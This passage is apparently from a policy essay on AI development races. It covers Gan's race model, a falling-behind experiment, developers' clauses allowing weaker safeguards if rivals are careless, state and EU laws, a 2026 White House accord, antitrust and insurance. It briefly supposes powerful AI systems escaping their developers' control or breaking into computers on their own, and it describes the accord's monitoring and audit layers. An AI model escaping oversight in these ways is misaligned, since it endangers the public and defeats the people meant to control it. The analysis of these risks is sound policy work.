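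*κ* determines how much arriving early improves the chance of winning. In Gan's baseline, *κ* is 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Slowing down by a month gives safety research more time, and Gan calls the resulting cut in danger *V*. With *N* laboratories, each responsible for an equal share of the danger, one that slows by itself cuts the industry's danger by only *V/N*. In return it gives up *r* in lost time and *κ(N − 1)π/N* in lost chances of winning, where *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. It slows only if the benefit is at least as large as the cost. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition

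*V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

If a single rule bound all the laboratories, nobody would lose ground to anyone else, and the condition would be just *V ≥ r*.

The baseline has three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half of the total. A racing laboratory's hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is about 33 times the 0.25% hurdle under a common rule. When the laboratories race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and they get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for their joint profits would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

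Gan then had one laboratory slow down while the other two chose their own best response:

| Research share of the laboratory that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if one slows | Risk if all do | Part of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even a laboratory that almost stops its capability research thus achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. This still lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, and its rivals slow down instead of speeding up.

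Most of the 18 points, however, come from Gan's formula, in which each laboratory contributes a third of the danger. If one laboratory nearly stopped and the others carried on as before, the formula would give a risk of about 61%. Only the remaining four points come from the rivals slowing down. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, only the winner's safety matters, so a laboratory that drops out does not automatically remove a share of the danger.

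The better assumption depends on the harm. If each powerful system might escape its developer's control, having one fewer reduces the danger. If the danger comes from a service that people want, they may use a rival's instead, as they did when Google kept LaMDA private.

Whether rivals slow down also depends on the size of the prize. Gan shows that when the first laboratory slows slightly, rivals slow too if the prize is large compared with what their businesses are worth anyway, and speed up if it is small. The baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so rivals slow only when the first laboratory makes a large cut. Nobody knows which side real companies are on.

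Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he chose the value of *κ* that makes the laboratories spend 50% on research. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces the race he assumes. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that his figure should be higher than theirs because it applies only to development at full speed.

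The number of competitors matters here too. Two laboratories would spend 11% on research and run a 53% risk, while four or five would go as fast as the model allows and run an 81% risk. Gan also found that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish after delays and keep some research private, and publication also helps foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

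Gan studies the speed of development, which a company can maintain while it withholds a product. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it did not promise to slow its research. In Gan's terms, a company that serves fewer customers has more computing power left for research. The 27% is therefore a rough estimate of what a laboratory might achieve by pausing its research, and it can't be applied to Google's refusal to launch a chatbot.

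### An experiment on falling behind

Both race models assume that the players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. Participants played in pairs, and each chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

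The researchers varied only the size of that risk. A participant who always chose unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people facing a higher risk would choose safety more often, and that general attitudes to risk would help explain people's choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants in the 90% group chose unsafe development about as often as those in the 60% group.

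Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants imitated their opponents. Their odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. The effect of being ahead was less certain. When both had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the participant had just played unsafe, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds.

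The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Google's rush to release Bard and xAI's launch of Grok 4 fit the idea that developers take less care when they are behind. But in the experiment, a setback affected only the participant who had taken the risk. A company can impose much of its risk on other people, which gives it less reason to be careful than the participants had.

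The evidence on imitation is more useful for judging restraint. People who copy a rival's carelessness may also copy its care, and participants were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had chosen it. They could respond because they learned after each round what their opponent had done. The laboratories in Gan's model can't respond to each other this way, because each picks one pace and keeps to it.

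In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. According to Gan's summary, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. This result is more hopeful than Gan's own baseline, in which the laboratories race at a 75% risk because he fitted the model to such a race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do. Anthropic hid the first Claude in 2022, and rumours about it apparently made OpenAI hurry.

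## What follows for safety norms, agreements and law

A norm of careful release is fragile when only the companies with much to lose follow it. Each company that ignores the norm can take customers from those that follow it, which makes caution more expensive for the rest. Google, for example, abandoned its caution after a rival succeeded.

Some norms have still spread, such as publishing a safety framework. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and Mistral, promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would do the same. California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026. Publishing a document costs much less than delaying a product, which probably explains why this norm spread more easily than withholding models did.

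### One company's scandal, every company's reputation

A scandal at one AI company can make people distrust the others. The careless company suffers only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the scandal.

Suppose there are five AI companies, and a scandal at one would cost it $1 billion and each of the others $500 million, for a total of $3 billion. A testing programme that costs $150 million and cuts the chance of a scandal by ten percentage points would save the industry $300 million on average. It would save the company that pays for it only $100 million, so the company skips it. These figures are invented, but whenever some of the damage falls on competitors, a company gains less from preventing a scandal than the industry does.

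Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this argument to an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. After that accident, nuclear operators realised that the public would blame all of them for the next one, wherever it happened, so the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. A mutual insurer owned by the operators takes the institute's assessments into account when it sets premiums.

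AI companies would find this harder to copy. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions, so they didn't compete for the same customers, and a regulator could close their plants. AI companies also share a reputation only partly. The public forgave ChatGPT for the kind of invented answers that had forced Meta to withdraw Galactica two weeks earlier, and xAI's app gained users during the scandal over Grok's images. A company that thinks the public will judge it separately has less reason to police its rivals, and one that sells itself as edgy may even benefit from the contrast.

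Customers give companies another reason to be careful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The developer decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add training with their own data before they compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

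*a + b/n^β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets how much accidents add, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, and *β* is how quickly training helps. If *β* is 0.5, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the cost of accidents.

Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because an agency with fewer accidents takes sales from the others. The developer may spend too little, because it has to share the benefit of its safety training with the agencies when they negotiate fees. This underspending is a problem because the developer's training improves the model for every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

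Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, where pressure from customers helps least. A travel agency will complain if its chatbot gives travelers bad legal advice, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same AI model to attack a hospital.

Staff have also pushed publicly for caution. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Developers compete fiercely for researchers, so they can't easily ignore this many of them. But staff also leave because an employer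 is too cautious, as Noam Shazeer did when Google would not release LaMDA.

### What developers say they will do if a rival is careless

The largest developers have written their worries about competitors into their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

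Anthropic had reserved a similar right in a footnote in October 2024. It wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Miami Herald's *Battle of the AI brands* reported that it had dropped a vow not to release models if it couldn't guarantee proper safeguards, at a time of growing competition. The Pentagon was also threatening to end a $200 million contract unless Anthropic loosened its restrictions on military use, though it was unclear whether the threat had anything to do with the change. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should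 do. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, so the promise doesn't apply if it thinks it is behind.

The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's framework describes some safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively". The company reasoned that these would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. This is vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't specify what would have to happen before Google lowered a safeguard.

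There is a good argument for such clauses. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a filter on another company's equally capable model prevents fewer attacks but still annoys customers whose requests are harmless. If the careful company loses those customers, less careful ones will have more influence over what happens next. An honest clause may also be better than an absolute promise that executives would break under pressure. OpenAI at least committed to telling the public if it uses its clause, whereas Google gave its staff looser standards in December 2022 without announcing the change.

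The argument works for misuse, since a criminal needs only one unguarded model, but it works badly for systems that might break into other computers on their own, because a second such system adds danger whatever the first developer has done. None of the clauses makes this distinction clearly enough to stop a company from applying the argument to the wrong kind of danger.

The clauses could also lead companies to lower their standards one after another. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than its rival, but that would still let its standards fall to just above those of the least careful developer with a comparable system. Those could be very low, given what independent testers have found at xAI and DeepSeek. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own.

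Six weeks after Anthropic dropped its vow, it withheld Mythos Preview, and gave up more by doing so than by any act of caution while the vow was in force. This complicates the criticism, because it shows that a company can weaken its promise without becoming less cautious. But outsiders then have to rely more on the judgment of whoever is running the company at the time.

### Whether the laws reach new entrants

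California's SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force. A large developer must publish its framework and follow it, and the state can fine the company for violating it. But the company writes the framework itself. If it includes a clause about less careful competitors, it can lower its safeguards in some circumstances and still comply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators originally wanted it to cover companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models, but amendments brought it close to California's law. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold for computing power than either state's law and no minimum revenue.

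| Law | Computing power used to train a model | Annual revenue | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Over 10^25 operations | No minimum | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

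An operation is a single calculation, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. In California, developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. The European rules require developers above the threshold to test their models, reduce severe risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

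xAI meets the American thresholds. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so once xAI became part of SpaceX, it could not avoid the most extensive duties by citing only its own revenue.

The American and European rules may not apply to DeepSeek. It trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The later training that turned the model into R1 added comparatively little. R1 therefore used about a thirtieth of the computing power that triggers the American laws and a third of the European threshold. However, the European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, so DeepSeek could not count on avoiding the European rules.

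Better training methods make the problem worse. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic is large and publishes safety reports anyway, but an entrant that trained as efficiently could release a comparable model without crossing the American threshold.

The thresholds are sensibly meant to spare universities and small companies from paperwork designed for the most dangerous systems. A developer can also estimate its computing power before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the numbers need regular revision. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It would do well to recommend a test based on capability alongside the one based on computing power.

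A law about catastrophes would also have done nothing about Character.AI, a small business whose chatbots allegedly caused harm through conversation rather than unusual technical ability. Another Californian law, SB 243, is a better fit. Since January 2026 it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are children to take breaks. It applies to operators of any size, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

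Rules about a particular use therefore tend to cover new entrants better than rules based on company size. For example, a state could suspend a robotaxi permit regardless of who owned the car. But regulators can write such rules only for uses they have thought of, and in 2022 few legislators were thinking about romantic chatbots for teenagers.

Some developers want governments to go further. In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for the US government to have the power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His complaint about the pace of legislation is fair, but that pace also means that other companies may be leading by the time a rule written around today's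 leaders takes effect.

### The call to slow down and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the same first step, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work.

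In 2022, Anthropic held back Claude without telling anyone. This time, every major rival knew what Anthropic wanted and had answered in public. But giving evaluators access doesn't by itself slow companies down, and no rival committed in its reply to a limit on how fast it would move.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Donald Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

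- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure that problems are fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people

The signatories also agreed to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to set safety standards.

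The board committee may be the most useful part of the agreement. OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and Google's reviewers could not be sure that their warnings about Bard would reach the executives who approved it. A committee that receives reports directly from auditors would make both failures less likely. But it would need the power to stop a launch, and the companies agreed only that it would oversee the work and ensure problems are dealt with.

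A company that breaks the agreement faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

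Trump said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, and that he would soon name someone to oversee it. Five days after the signing, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported the creation of a group led by Trump's director of national intelligence that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. It is unclear whether the group's job includes checking on the accord.

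The chemical industry's experience is a reason for doubt. American chemical companies set up a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme then had no real penalties, so a polluter could gain the reputation of a member without making the improvements expected of one. The accord's outside audits could make that harder, but only if somebody outside the company sees the results, which the signatories did not promise.

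The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. In Gan's model, it does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from moving faster. Audits might lead laboratories to do more safety research. But when Gan raised every laboratory's safety research in the model from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the laboratories offset part of the safety gain by racing faster, and the risk of catastrophe fell only from 75% to about 54%.

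Another weakness is that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral did not sign, though xAI did, which helps somewhat given its record. Trump showed little interest in asking Chinese companies to join. The American and Chinese governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he told reporters that he hadn't wanted to do anything because "we're leading".

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

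Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slower pace. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok. They argue that Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies the same day formed an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July.

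Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety.

The antitrust claim looks weak on the facts known so far. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it generally allows a company to respond independently to something a rival has published. Musk's three words are weak evidence of an agreement, and nobody announced a date, a limit or a penalty. Private messages between the companies could change this assessment.

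An actual agreement to slow down would be at greater legal risk, even if its aim were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Companies that agreed to delay releases because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

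Shared testing standards carry less antitrust risk. Gan notes that, according to Justice Department guidance, courts should judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", which weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. Even so, the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the regular meetings promised in the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

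Amodei anticipated the difficulty in his essay. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies, or at least enabled them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

Clearer guidance from regulators might be enough for audits, incident reports and security, because companies can cooperate on those without agreeing how much to produce. It would do less for a slowdown, because guidance can explain the law but can't change it. If the law doesn't let rivals agree on a pace, someone else has to set it, such as a government. Having a government set the pace would also avoid the risk that companies with a comfortable lead would use a safety exemption from competition law to stop competing.

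The lawsuit leaves companies free to slow down alone, but doing so can let a less careful rival take first place. If they try to prevent that together, they take a legal risk.

### Making companies pay, or insure

Liability could reduce the advantage of being careless, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. That reason is weaker for a company that can't pay, but Boomhower found that compulsory bonds worked on such companies in the Texas oil industry.

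An insurer can act somewhat like a regulator by charging careless customers more, requiring safeguards, inspecting the business, or refusing cover. But customers also have less reason to be careful when an insurer pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and that they often don't. Insurers sometimes underprice a risk to win customers, or encourage them to meet requirements on paper without reducing the risk.

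Trout recommends compulsory insurance for AI developers that covers only catastrophic accidents, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Market pressure already gives companies some reason to avoid everyday failures that annoy their customers. A single specialised insurer would cover a few major developers, which would ideally own it together as a mutual. A developer could not satisfy the rule with a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because it would be paying itself to bear its own risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

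American nuclear law already contains a version of this idea. Each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more, every operator has to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it runs. An operator therefore has a financial stake in its competitors' safety as well as its own. A similar rule for AI would make careful companies pay for careless ones' accidents. That sounds unfair, but it would give the careful companies a strong reason to insist on inspections.

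Pricing the risk would be hard. An insurer in Texas could look up what it costs to plug a well and how often a firm had broken the rules, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Insurers have covered nuclear accidents and terrorism without much data, usually with limits on what they would pay, so the lack of records doesn't rule out cover, but early premiums would partly be guesses. No insurer could pay for the very worst outcomes, which might leave no survivors to compensate.

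Heavy duties can also protect large companies from competition. If audits and compliance cost $5 million a year whatever a developer's size, they would take 1% of revenue at a company with sales of $500 million and 10% at one with sales of $50 million. A mutual insurer owned by the leading developers could add to the problem. If a newcomer needed its cover to operate, it would need its rivals' approval to compete.

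Critics accuse Anthropic of wanting this. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei called the general dispute over regulation "complicated", because the effect of rules depends on their content. By his account, Anthropic makes a great effort to propose rules that would "disadvantage (slow down)" the leading developers.

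The critics' suspicion is reasonable, since a company can sincerely fear a technology and still benefit from rules that burden its rivals. But it applies much less to the California and New York laws, which put the heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue and very few on small developers, than to compulsory insurance with no exemption, which would burden small developers most. Tsoy found that minimum safety standards increase investment in safety, but that very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

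Regulators can't remove this conflict, because entrants include both cautious and less cautious companies. A costly rule in 2022 might have stopped Character.AI, but it might also have stopped Anthropic, then a small company that had finished a chatbot and chosen not to release it. The best compromise is probably to base insurance and audit requirements on what a system can do and who will use it, with the price rising with the danger. A small developer with a harmless product would pay little, while one offering companionship to children, or publishing the weights of a capable hacking model, would have to show that it could pay for the consequences.
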